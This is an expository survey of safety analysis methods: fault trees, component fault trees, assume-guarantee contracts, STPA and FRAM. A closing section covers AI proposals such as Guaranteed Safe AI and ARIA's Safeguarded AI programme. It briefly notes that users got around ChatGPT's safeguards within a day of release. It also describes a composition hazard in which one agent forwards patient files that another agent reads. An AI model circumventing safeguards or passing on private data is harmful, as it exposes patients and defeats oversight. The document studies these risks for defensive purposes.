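In a fault tree, the shared cause becomes its own basic event. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), which compares ways to calculate how often safety systems fail when needed, models a pair of redundant channels this way, with one independent failure for each channel and one common failure for both. In the general method, described by Ruijters and Stoelinga, the analyst replaces each affected failure with an OR gate and puts the component's own fault and the shared cause beneath it. The generators, which had one minimal cut set with two members, then have a second that contains only the shared cause.

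The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan lost its backup power in this way. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and put all but one of the generators out of action. Some were undamaged but useless because the water had flooded the switchgear that connected them to the plant. Several of the reactors also lost their batteries, and three reactor cores melted.

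The handbook's AND gate, with two diesel generators and a battery under it, is a small version of this arrangement. By design, the plant would lose power only after many separate failures, but the flood caused them all at once. A β estimated from ordinary generator faults, such as bad fuel or careless maintenance, would have been of little use for assessing this danger, because the chance of a tsunami has to be estimated from the history of the coast. An event tree that began with the loss of the grid and then assumed the generators' normal reliability would also have been wrong, because the same earthquake cut the power lines and caused the tsunami.

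The hard part is noticing that failures share a cause. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that no automated method can find a shared cause from the fault tree alone, because it depends on things outside the tree. Instead, experts look through the cut sets for components with a common weakness, a process Ruijters and Stoelinga call "quite informal". Software can help once someone has identified the cause. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of an engine that bursts and throws debris into several parts of an aircraft. The user specifies which faults the debris triggers and whether they occur together or in sequence, and the program builds the fault tree and calculates the probabilities. It treats all other faults as independent.

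### Component fault trees

A classic fault tree shows how failures can combine to cause one top event. A large system needs several such trees, and the same component, such as a pump, may appear in many of them. If somebody replaces the pump, an analyst has to find every place in the trees where it matters.

*Advances in Component Fault Trees*, by Kaiser, Schneider and colleagues, dates the alternative to 2003. Each component gets its own small fault tree. According to *ALFRED* (Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann, 2015), this tree has failure modes at its ports, the points where the component receives something from other components or passes something on. Input failure modes are problems that arrive from outside, and output failure modes are problems that the component passes on. Gates in the tree connect the input failure modes and the component's internal faults to the output failure modes. The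 analyst then connects the ports in the same way as the real components are connected, which generates the fault tree for the system.

For the hospital, the small trees could look like this:

Generator: no output = engine fault OR no cooling water

Waterworks: no water = pump fault OR (no grid power AND standby supply fails)

Wards: no power = no grid power AND no output from generator 1 AND no output from generator 2

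Connecting the ports means substituting one formula into another. "No cooling water" at each generator becomes the waterworks' whole formula, and after some tidying up, the wards lose power in any of these cases:

- the grid and the pumps fail;
- the grid and the pumps' standby supply fail;
- the grid and both engines fail.

The last of these is the coincidence that the event tree counted. The second is much worse. In the first section, a long power cut stopped the water pumps half the time, so the hospital will lose its backup in about half of all long power cuts. The engineer who described the generator only had to know that it needs water, and the one who described the waterworks only had to know that it needs electricity, so neither had to notice that the hospital's backup depends on the grid.

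An analyst can also draw a component's fault tree once and reuse it. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains to analyze complex, software-controlled systems* (2021) models a computer with two identical processors and a single power supply. It uses one processor fault tree twice and connects both copies to a separate power supply component, so the model includes the processors' shared dependence on that supply.

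### What the 2019 theorem proves

Greiner, Munk and Nordmann (2019) prove in *Compositionality of Component Fault Trees* that, under certain conditions, connecting correct small fault trees produces a correct large one.

In this model, a component receives messages, changes its internal state and sends messages. Its fault tree is a formula that lists which combinations of bad inputs could cause a particular bad output. Roughly, the tree is correct if it leaves out no such combination. The test is to compare the component's behaviour in normal and faulty surroundings. If the faults don't add up to any of the listed combinations, the output in question must be the same in both. A tree that lists too many combinations is pessimistic but still correct.

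The theorem states that if one component feeds another and each has a correct tree, substitution produces a correct tree for the pair. In the terms of the first section, this is strict compositionality, where the result for each part is a formula and the fixed rule is substitution.

The proof depends on several conditions. Components must be deterministic, meaning that the same message in the same state always has the same effect and a component never chooses between two outputs. A language model that picks its words partly at random would not qualify. The formulas may contain only input events and may not use NOT. The connection must run one way, which rules out loops such as the one between the grid and the phones. The definitions don't include clock time or probability, so the theorem guarantees that the combined tree misses no combination of faults, but not that estimates of their likelihood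 are right. The theorem also assumes that the small trees are correct, and most of the engineering work is in getting them right.

These models also miss failures that don't spread through a port. Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann test their method on a radio-controlled car that brakes when either of two ultrasonic sensors detects an obstacle. Both sensors draw power from one battery. But the ports in the car's design represent the exchange of data, and the battery exchanges none, so the sensors' fault trees leave out its failure. Höfig et al. therefore add a separate kind of link, which makes any failure of the battery trigger every failure mode of the sensors. They admit that this overestimates the risk. The fix is reasonable, but it still relies on someone remembering to add the link.

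### Do component trees help in practice?

Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues (2013), in *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, had 18 people from industry and academia use both methods on modelling tasks from aviation. The number of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the methods, but participants rated component trees much more highly for consistency, clarity and ease of maintenance. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Short tasks also seem a poor test of a method whose main advantages should appear when a large system changes.

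Engineers at Siemens and Bosch report similar advantages in *Model-based Reliability and Safety* (Höfig, Joanni and colleagues, 2018), which compares the two kinds of tree on two real, anonymised industrial systems. They found it easier to see where a change belonged, and they expect teams to ask each other better questions. If one component's team finds that a wrong input signal would be dangerous, it has to ask the upstream team what could produce one, which that team may never have considered.

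They also advise against copying a component's tree to represent a redundant pair, unless there is a separate search for causes of failure that the two copies share. Copying is quick, but it can hide those causes. They warn that reusing a tree in a new system can be very risky if nobody reconsiders the surroundings. Contracts, which state what a component assumes about its environment, are meant to control this risk. When they generated a classic tree from one of their component models, it was logically identical to the one drawn by hand but hard to follow, which is a problem because the authorities that approve such systems often expect a classic tree. Commercial tools are also not fully mature. Ansys' *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*, a page in a software manual, describes the feature as a beta version whose cut-set calculations are "not yet fully qualified".

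### Where the method breaks down

A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody has thought of. The 1981 handbook describes its contents as "the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst". With component trees, the people who know each part well can list its failures, which probably helps, but a failure mode that nobody lists at a port will be missing from the tree of every system built with that component.

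Time is another difficulty. A basic fault tree records whether components fail, but not when or for how long. Suppose each generator has a 10% chance of breaking down at some point in a two-week blackout, and a repair takes one day. A basic tree gives a probability of 0.01 that both fail. But the hospital loses power only if the second generator breaks down while the first is being repaired. If breakdowns are equally likely at any time, the probability of that is about 0.0014, roughly one seventh of the basic tree's figure. The order of events can matter too, as when a standby unit starts running only after the main one has failed. Engineers have developed dynamic fault trees, which can represent sequences and spares, and other extensions that include repair, but these are harder to calculate.

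Another assumption in standard trees is that an additional failure can never make things better. Ruijters and Stoelinga give a counterexample in which a safety valve has failed and a working pump causes an explosion. If the pump had failed too, there would have been no explosion. Representing this requires a NOT gate, which some extended methods allow but the 2019 theorem does not.

The pump does harm by working properly, and software often does the same. The handbook already distinguishes faults from failures, using an example from the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer an order and then two revisions, using a different messenger each time. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong sequence, and the battle went worse as a result. The handbook counts this as a fault although nobody failed, so a fault tree can include harmful events of this kind.

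It is harder to know which ones to include and what probability to give them. Suppose that in the hot-afternoon blackout from the previous section, a program decides to lower the water pressure. It does this every hot afternoon, as specified, so it has no failure rate to look up. The analyst instead needs the probability of a hot afternoon on which the hospital is running its generators. A second copy of the program on another computer would not help, because it would make the same decision at the same moment, as if β were 1. An analyst who works backwards from a blackout on the wards might still find the program by asking why the water pressure fell, but one who starts from a list of the ways each component can fail would miss it, because the program isn't on the list.

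## Contracts and interfaces between component models

If an engineer copies a component's fault tree into a new system, the tree may be wrong there because it relies on assumptions about the component's original surroundings. A contract states what a component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, connect the demand for contracts with a change in the aircraft and car industries. From the 1980s, manufacturers bought whole subsystems from suppliers and found some errors only when they put the subsystems together, which caused delays and extra cost.

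### What has to match at an interface

Results about two parts can be combined only if they describe the interface in the same terms. If a water company reports average daily pressure but a hospital's generators need a minimum pressure, the minimum can't be calculated from the average. One part's guarantees must also cover the other's assumptions. Finally, the interface must include every route by which something important passes between the parts. In the radio-controlled car, it left out the electricity that the sensors drew from a shared battery.

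In the hot-afternoon blackout, the generators relied on a water pressure that the waterworks did not always guarantee. Anyone can see the gap by comparing the generators' assumption with the waterworks' guarantee, but only if both have been written down.

A component must also keep its properties when it is installed in a larger system. For example, a sensor that reports within 20 milliseconds on a test bench may take longer once its software shares a processor with other programs. Ihirwe, Mazzini and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS*, call this requirement composability, to distinguish it from compositionality.

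### The algebra of contracts

Benveniste and colleagues describe behaviour in terms of runs. A run is one possible history of everything observable at the interface, such as every pressure, temperature and signal over time. A component *M* is the set of runs that it allows. The assumption *A* and the guarantee *G* are sets of runs too, and *M* satisfies the contract (A, G) if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. When the assumption fails, the component may do anything. We can therefore extend the guarantee to include every run where the assumption fails, replacing *G* with "*G* or not *A*", without changing which components satisfy the contract. A contract is in saturated form if its guarantee already includes those runs.

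Suppose a chemical plant has a pressure sensor and a controller that can shut a valve:

- if the sensor stays below 60 degrees, it reports excess pressure within 20 milliseconds;
- the controller shuts the valve within 50 milliseconds of a report.

In saturated form, the sensor's guarantee becomes "a report within 20 milliseconds, or a sensor at 60 degrees or more". For two saturated contracts, the contract of the pair is

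G = G₁ and G₂

A = (A₁ and A₂) or not (G₁ and G₂)

The first line gives the expected result that the valve shuts within 20 + 50 = 70 milliseconds of excess pressure, as long as the sensor stays below 60 degrees. This assumes that a report arrives the moment the sensor sends it. If a slow network connects the sensor to the valve, the network needs its own contract.

The second line gives the pair's assumption, which can be weaker than "A₁ and A₂" because each component is part of the other's environment and may meet some of its assumptions. Suppose the controller also assumes that reports come at least 10 milliseconds apart, and the sensor guarantees this below 60 degrees. "A₁ and A₂" would still require the rest of the plant to ensure the spacing, but the extra term removes this requirement. In any run below 60 degrees with reports too close together, the sensor has broken its guarantee,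 so the formula adds that run to the assumption. The rest of the plant then only has to keep the sensor below 60 degrees. Adding these runs is safe because components that satisfy their contracts never produce them.

Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each component satisfies its own contract, the pair satisfies the combined one. When the contracts are in saturated form, every run of a component that satisfies its contract lies within its guarantee. Any run of the pair is a run of both components, so it lies within both guarantees. This result is strict compositionality, with contracts as the results for the parts. The theorem also covers components that can behave in several ways in the same situation and components that feed each other in a loop, both of which the 2019 theorem on component fault trees excludes.

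One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

A sensor that works up to 80 degrees and reports within 15 milliseconds refines the original contract, so it can replace the old sensor and the 70-millisecond result still holds without new analysis. A sensor that reports within 5 milliseconds but works only up to 50 degrees does not refine the contract, even though it is faster. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, 2021) lists an accident of this type. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight because of guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, which never flew fast enough sideways to exceed the software's limits.

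### When the assumption fails

Fire is an obvious cause of rising pressure in a chemical plant, and it will soon heat the sensor past 60 degrees. After that, the contract requires nothing of the sensor, so every component will still have satisfied its contract even if the valve stays open and the plant explodes.

Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a contract as active when its assumption and guarantee both hold, failing when only the assumption holds, and idle when the assumption does not hold. During the fire, the sensor's contract is idle. The saturated guarantee explicitly includes "or a sensor at 60 degrees or more", so this is not a flaw in the algebra, but people tend to pass on the 70-millisecond figure without that condition.

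The engineers can write a second contract for hot conditions, though they may have to change the design to satisfy it. For example, the sensor could send an all-clear signal every 20 milliseconds, and the controller could shut the valve whenever 50 milliseconds pass without one. The controller would then shut the valve if a fire destroyed the sensor. This would not help if the heat made the sensor keep sending the all-clear.

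Benveniste and colleagues work through a similar arrangement with a control unit and a monitoring unit. The contract for normal operation assumes that the control unit works and guarantees that the system's output is on only when two inputs are both on. The contract for emergencies assumes that the monitoring unit works and guarantees that the output is never on while the first input is off. Two contracts for the same system combine differently from contracts for two components. The system must meet both guarantees whenever at least one of the assumptions holds, so the combined contract assumes that the two units never fail together.

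Separate assessments of the two units do not determine how likely they are to fail together, and a fire could easily disable both. The contract is useful because it requires somebody to state in writing, where others can see it, that the units will not both fail, but it provides no evidence that this claim is true.

### Properties that every part has and the whole lacks

During the Texas winter storm of 2021, gas-fired power stations ran short of gas, and pumping gas often takes electricity. A simplified pair of contracts would be:

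- the power station assumes that it gets gas, and guarantees electricity;
- the gas company assumes that it gets electricity, and guarantees gas.

The combined contract does not guarantee gas or electricity, even though each part seems to provide what the other needs. The saturated guarantees are "electricity or no gas" and "gas or no electricity". Both are true when everything runs, but also when nothing does. The contract therefore allows a total blackout, after which neither company can restart without the other's output.

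The circular argument is sound if it has a starting point and a delay. If both companies are running now, and each guarantees its output for the next minute as long as it has received its input up to now, then neither will stop. After a blackout the starting point is missing, so grid operators keep some generators that can start without outside power.

Two components may also impose constraints on each other that no run can satisfy. The combined system then has no runs, so it satisfies every contract vacuously. An analyst who finds that a combined system meets all its guarantees should also check that it has at least one run.

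Spera proved in 2026 that two AI agents can be safe separately and unsafe together. The proof above shows that a guarantee carries over to the pair if it holds in all surroundings. But the agent that reads patients' files is safe only if nobody forwards what it reads. Testing that agent alone never challenges this assumption, and the agent that sends e-mail breaks it. A plain verdict of "safe" omits the assumption, but a contract would state it, provided that somebody had thought of forwarding.

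### Probabilities and fault trees

Real sensors don't keep their guarantees every time. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, therefore attach a probability distribution to some of the inputs that come from the environment. A component satisfies a contract with level β if it keeps its guarantee with probability at least β. Other inputs, such as an operator's decisions, may have no known distribution, and the component has to reach level β whatever values they take. If two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the pair satisfies the combined contract with level β₁ × β₂, which is about 0.989 for a sensor at 0.99 and a controller at 0.999.

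The levels multiply because the definition treats the two sets of random inputs as independent. It does not allow two contracts to share a random input, or one contract to treat as random something that the other component controls. But separate inputs can have a common cause. For example, a fire can raise the temperatures of both the sensor and the controller.

Dependence between the components hardly matters in this example, because Fréchet's lower limit for the probability that both keep their guarantees is 0.99 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.989, almost the same as the product. In general, dependence makes little difference when a system needs all its components and failures are rare. It does matter for backups, as the hospital's two generators showed. If the plant has two sensors and needs only one, its owner wants to know how often both break their guarantees, but the theorem gives the probability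 that both keep them.

Contracts also help with fault trees, since they define what counts as a failure. If failing means breaking a contract, the valve can miss the 70-millisecond limit in only three ways, which go under an OR gate:

- the sensor breaks its guarantee while below 60 degrees;
- the controller breaks its guarantee;
- the sensor reaches 60 degrees.

An analyst who started from a list of sensor and controller faults could easily miss the last of these, because the temperature can pass 60 degrees without anything being broken. Here it follows directly from the sensor's contract.

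The contract-based safety analysis in CHESS, an open-source toolset that Ihirwe and colleagues describe, defines component failure in this way. It attributes the failure of a larger component to its parts, its environment or both. CHESS can also generate fault trees from "error models", which describe how a component moves from a working state to a faulty one. In one example, a fault with probability 0.05 leaves a component's energy stuck at zero. Engineers have used CHESS in fields including aviation, cars, space and telecommunications.

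### Computing with contracts

The formula for combining contracts gives a correct result, but the result is usually clumsy because it still includes signals inside the system. The owner of the plant wants to know how soon the valve shuts after the pressure rises, not when the report arrives. Pacti, an open-source Python package, combines contracts and then removes these internal variables.

Graebener and colleagues illustrate this with two components in a row. The first takes an input *i* between 0 and 2 and guarantees an output *o* with o + i ≤ 3. The second assumes o ≤ 5 and guarantees an output o′ with o + 2o′ ≥ 6. Since *o* is at most 3 − i, 2o′ must be at least 6 − (3 − i). The contract of the pair is therefore

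assume 0 ≤ i ≤ 2, guarantee 2o′ ≥ i + 3

The assumption o ≤ 5 has disappeared because the first component never puts out more than 3.

When Pacti removes variables, it may have to strengthen the assumptions or weaken the guarantees, which loses information. For a large system, the result depends on the order in which the analyst combines the parts. Every resulting contract is valid, but a valid contract can guarantee nothing, so the analyst has to choose the order with some care.

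Graebener and colleagues extend Pacti to find which component caused a system failure. Their extension records which component-level statements went into each system-level guarantee. When a guarantee fails, an engineer can trace the failure to the component that broke its contract without checking every statement in the system. They demonstrate the method on examples inspired by a self-driving car from the DARPA Urban Challenge, a robot-car competition run by the US defence research agency. The method has two limits that matter for risk assessment. It cannot find a fault that has not yet affected a system-level guarantee, and it starts from a log in which the system's own assumptions held, so it does not cover the fire in the chemical plant.

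### Wiring diagrams

Engineers rarely describe a whole system in one kind of model. They may use differential equations for the pressure in a pipe, a state machine for the controller, and plain text for the requirements. Category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through their relations, can connect such models. *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, Fleming and Vasilakopoulou, 2020) does this with wiring diagrams, which look much like engineering block diagrams.

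A box in a wiring diagram starts out empty. It specifies only which types of input and output a component has, and a wire can connect an output to an input only if their types match. Several connected boxes form a larger box. If X stands for the inner boxes side by side and Y for the outer box, the wiring consists of two functions:

f_in: X_out × Y_in → X_in

f_out: X_out → Y_out

The first function assigns each inner input a source, either an inner output or an input from outside. The second determines which inner outputs are visible from outside. In the chemical plant, the sensor takes pressure and temperature from outside, the controller takes the sensor's report, and only the position of the valve is visible from outside. Because inner outputs can return to inner inputs, the diagrams allow feedback.

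The analyst then fills the boxes with state machines, equations or contracts. Each kind of content has a rule for combining the boxes according to how they are wired. The rule must give the same result whether the analyst combines everything at once or in stages, which rules out the order dependence that Pacti accepts to keep its answers short. Bakirtzis and colleagues also show that their version of contracts includes the usual assume-guarantee contracts as a special case.

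Bakirtzis considers the combination of models of one kind to be a largely solved problem. The dissertation's main contribution is to connect models of different kinds, so that contradictions between requirements, behaviour and hardware layout can't go unnoticed. It applies the method to safety contracts and to cyberattacks in which an intruder first learns how a component behaves and then hijacks it. Physicists routinely use related diagrams to describe quantum processes, but Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that wiring diagrams had little tool support for engineering. The mathematics also can't add a connection that the modeller leaves out, so a diagram that omits a battery shared by two sensors will be wrong even though it is consistent.

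### AI proposals that rest on composable models

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees like those society expects of aircraft. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. They argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss a dangerous input. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

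This is effectively a contract, with the world model as the assumption and the specification as the guarantee. It has the same weakness, because the guarantee holds relative to the world model and is of little use if that model omits the equivalent of the fire. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and to be conservative where feasible. This is hard for a chemical plant, and nobody knows how to do it for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

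AI developers also use "world model" to mean what a system learns about its environment in order to predict it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why these learned models are not enough for safety analysis. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes if visibility drops on a particular road with particular sensors. Learned models usually leave out the operating assumptions and safety limits needed to work that out.

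*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was a position paper. The largest attempt to put its ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple launched the programme, which has been running since mid-2024. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents.

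The programme has since changed its plans. Nora Ammann gives two reasons in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*: AI had advanced faster than expected, and international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The agency moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

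The work so far is mostly research and early models. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed in September 2026 that several of the theory projects had closed and at least eleven were still active, including two on the category theory of connected systems. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead those two, published a paper in April 2026 on using assume-guarantee reasoning to combine Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. The agency is still recruiting, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security product, which AI tools will verify and a rival team will attack. The next deadline is 31 October 2026.

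The common language for all these models is still a goal, and the toolkit is under construction. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. An earlier US programme set a precedent for part of the plan. It put mathematically verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. But the effort needed to verify software this way has grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI can change this.

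Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. The plan also includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs. In the chemical plant, such a monitor could raise the alarm when the sensor reached 60 degrees. That seems a better way to handle the fire than a longer proof, provided the monitor itself keeps working in the heat.

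The Gaia Network is a looser proposal, which its designers describe as a practical route to an earlier plan of Dalrymple's. Many people would publish causal models of the things they know best, such as a single farm, instead of building one formal world model. The models would exchange estimates, and rival models of the same thing would compete on the accuracy of their predictions. In 2023 a company called Digital Gaia built a prototype for farming and conservation projects, with partners including an organisation that manages several such projects in Colombia. Each plot of land had its own model, which combined the project's reports with satellite data to estimate how well the land was doing. The designers reported that the company had lacked the funding to turn the prototype into a finished product. The wider network, including its markets for knowledge, has not been built.

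Its designers argue that the network would become more truthful as it grew. If users can filter out bad models, the network will converge on the truth, and if the network contains enough truth, filtering out bad models will be easy. They present this as a heuristic argument, and it has the same structure as the contracts for gas and electricity. The argument is consistent both with a network that works and with one that fills up with bad models. The filtering would depend on "trust models", which estimate how reliable each source is, and the prototype did not fully include them.

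## Hazards that arise without a component failing

A fault tree covers only the failures an analyst has listed, and a contract only the assumptions engineers have stated, so neither helps much with an accident in which nothing fails and which depends on an assumption nobody considered. Analysts can look for such accidents with two methods. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they examine the commands and feedback that pass between controllers and the things they control. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they examine how ordinary variations in linked activities can combine to cause an accident.

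The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State in which no part of any car failed. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries moved these cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

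### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within certain constraints. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from each other, and the pressure in a deep-water well must stay below a safe level. Controllers enforce these constraints, and an accident happens when they don't enforce them adequately. This can be because a part breaks, but also because a program correctly implements the wrong requirements or an inspector never hears about a problem.

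A controller can be a program, a person or a whole organisation. It sends commands, called "control actions", to the process it controls and receives feedback about the results. Its process model is its current picture of the state of that process, and its control algorithm is the rule it uses to choose commands based on that picture.

The Mars Polar Lander shows how a process model can go wrong without a fault in any component. Sensors in the landing legs were supposed to signal touchdown, after which the software would immediately shut down the descent engines. But the sensors also produced signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point, but the engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software registered a landing and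 shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) presents a lander crash of this type as a loop in which the vibration of the legs leads to false feedback, then a wrong process model, and finally an unsafe command.

Two controllers can also have different models of the same process. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until it detects a landing. In 2012, a Tupolev made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and applied high engine power to stop faster. The reversers stayed shut, so the engines pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The software enforced the constraint against reversing in the air, but this helped to break the constraint that an aircraft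 must stop before the runway ends.

Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly enough to include backup devices, maintenance procedures, insurance, regulation and workplace culture. This lets analysts describe a software error and a negligent regulator in the same terms, but it also means that almost any accident can count as inadequate control. It is therefore hard to see what accident could refute the model. The better test is whether an analysis based on the model finds hazards that other methods miss.

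### STPA on a train door

STPA has four steps. An automatic train door is small enough to show all of them.

The analyst begins with the losses that people want to avoid. Here these are a passenger falling out of the train, a closing door hitting somebody, and people remaining stuck inside during an emergency. The analyst then looks for hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The train door has three:

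- crush: the doors close on a person in the doorway;
- fall: the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform;
- trap: people cannot get out in an emergency.

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components when identifying hazards. An analyst who writes down "sensor failure" has settled on one cause and may overlook the others. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the doors must not close on a person".

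The second step is to draw the control structure. A small computer, the door controller, sends commands to a motor that moves the doors. Sensors report the position of the doors and whether the doorway is clear. Other signals show whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe.

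| Command | Not giving it | Giving it | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | During an emergency (trap); after the doors have closed on someone (crush) | While the train is moving or away from a platform (fall) | Too late in an emergency (trap) | Stopping too soon in an emergency (trap) |
| Close | Before the train moves off (fall) | While someone is in the doorway (crush); during an evacuation (trap) | Before passengers have finished boarding (crush); after the train has started (fall) | Stopping before the doors are fully closed (fall) |

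Every entry includes a context, because no command is dangerous in itself. An engineer can write an entry as a list of four items: the controller, whether it gives the command, the command, and the context. A computer can then generate all the candidates. With *k* commands and *n* context variables that can take v₁, v₂, …, vₙ values, their number is

2 × k × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

The full door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing). With four yes-or-no context variables, for motion, platform, emergency and a clear doorway, there are 2 × 4 × 2⁴ = 128 candidates. The engineers cross out the harmless ones and then consider the timing of the rest. The list doesn't depend on anyone imagining a failure, but it is complete only for the variables it includes, which the analyst takes from the hazards. It also grows quickly, reaching 8,192 candidates with ten yes-or-no variables.

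Examining every context can reveal conflicts between constraints. If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, passengers may be trapped if the doors stay shut and may fall out if they open. No program for the door controller resolves this conflict. A better solution is to change something other than the controller, for example by letting passengers walk through to the next carriage.

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could arise and how a safe command could fail to have the intended effect. Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for this step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because new practitioners may get stuck on it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) summarises this structure as four kinds of scenario, which the train door can illustrate.

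| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The feedback is correct, but the controller gives an unsafe command | The program opens the doors whenever the train stops, even in a tunnel |
| The feedback is wrong, late or missing | The sensor cannot detect a thin strap, so the doors close on a passenger's coat |
| The command is correct, but the equipment doesn't carry it out | A broken cable keeps the command "open" from reaching the motor during a fire |
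| The equipment receives the command, but the process doesn't respond as expected | A crowd pressing against the doors jams them |

Only the broken cable would appear on an ordinary list of component failures. The analyst turns each scenario into a design requirement, such as a sensor that can detect a strap. STPA doesn't calculate how likely each scenario is.

STPA would have had a fair chance of identifying the hazard behind the hot-afternoon blackout, in which the water company lowered the pressure and a hospital's generators shut down. The control structure would include "lower the pressure" as a command, and the analyst would have to ask when that command is dangerous. One answer is "while the hospital is running on its generators", and the diagram would show that the waterworks gets no feedback about that. But the analyst would see this only if the diagram included the hospital. An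 STPA of the waterworks alone, with dry taps as the only hazard, could easily miss it.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

STPA looks for commands that are unsafe in some context. FRAM, which Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, looks for combinations of activities that can be dangerous even when each activity stays within its normal range. The analyst divides the system into functions, which are activities that people or machines carry out, such as a guard checking a train's doors before departure. Each function is described with up to six aspects.

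| Aspect | Meaning | In the guard's check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it transforms | The doors have closed |
| Output | The result | The signal to depart |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The train is standing at the platform |
| Resource | What the activity consumes | The guard's attention |
| Control | What regulates the activity | The rulebook |
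| Time | Limits on timing | The seconds left before departure |

Two functions are coupled when the output of the first serves as a different aspect of the second. For example, boarding is coupled to the guard's check because the time boarding ends determines how long the guard has left.

Suppose the timetable allows 45 seconds at the platform. Boarding takes between 20 and 35 seconds, closing the doors takes 5, and the guard has the rest to look along the platform. On a typical day, boarding takes 25 seconds and the guard has 15. One crowded morning the train arrives 5 seconds late, which is within the tolerance, and boarding takes 35 seconds. That leaves the guard with 45 − 5 − 35 − 5 = 0 seconds. The guard glances along the platform and gives the signal. The door sensor cannot detect a thin strap, but nobody has worried about this because the guard always looks.

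FRAM's term for such a combination is resonance. Analysts look for it where several activities affect the same decision, or where one activity affects many others, and ask what happens if they all reach the edge of their acceptable range together. This may happen more often than it would by chance, since the same crowds can both delay the train and slow boarding.

### What a fault tree does not prompt an analyst to ask

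A fault tree can represent many of these events once somebody has thought of them. An analyst could put "doors close on a strap and the train leaves" at the top, with "sensor cannot detect straps" and "guard does not look" under an AND gate. But the method does not prompt the analyst to look for such events. Analysts often leave software out of a fault tree or put it in a single box labelled "software failure", and programmers cannot tell from it what to fix. STPA requires the analyst to go through the commands that the software can give and find the contexts in which they would be dangerous, even when they follow the specification exactly.

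STPA also handles human decisions in more detail than a fault tree, which usually reduces them to success or failure. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, workers reported a successful pressure test although oil was already seeping into the well. They had followed the required procedure, but a clogged pipe had made a key instrument reading invalid, and they had no way of knowing this. A fault tree might have led engineers to prevent clogs. Analysing the feedback would also have led them to consider how the workers could find out that a reading was invalid.

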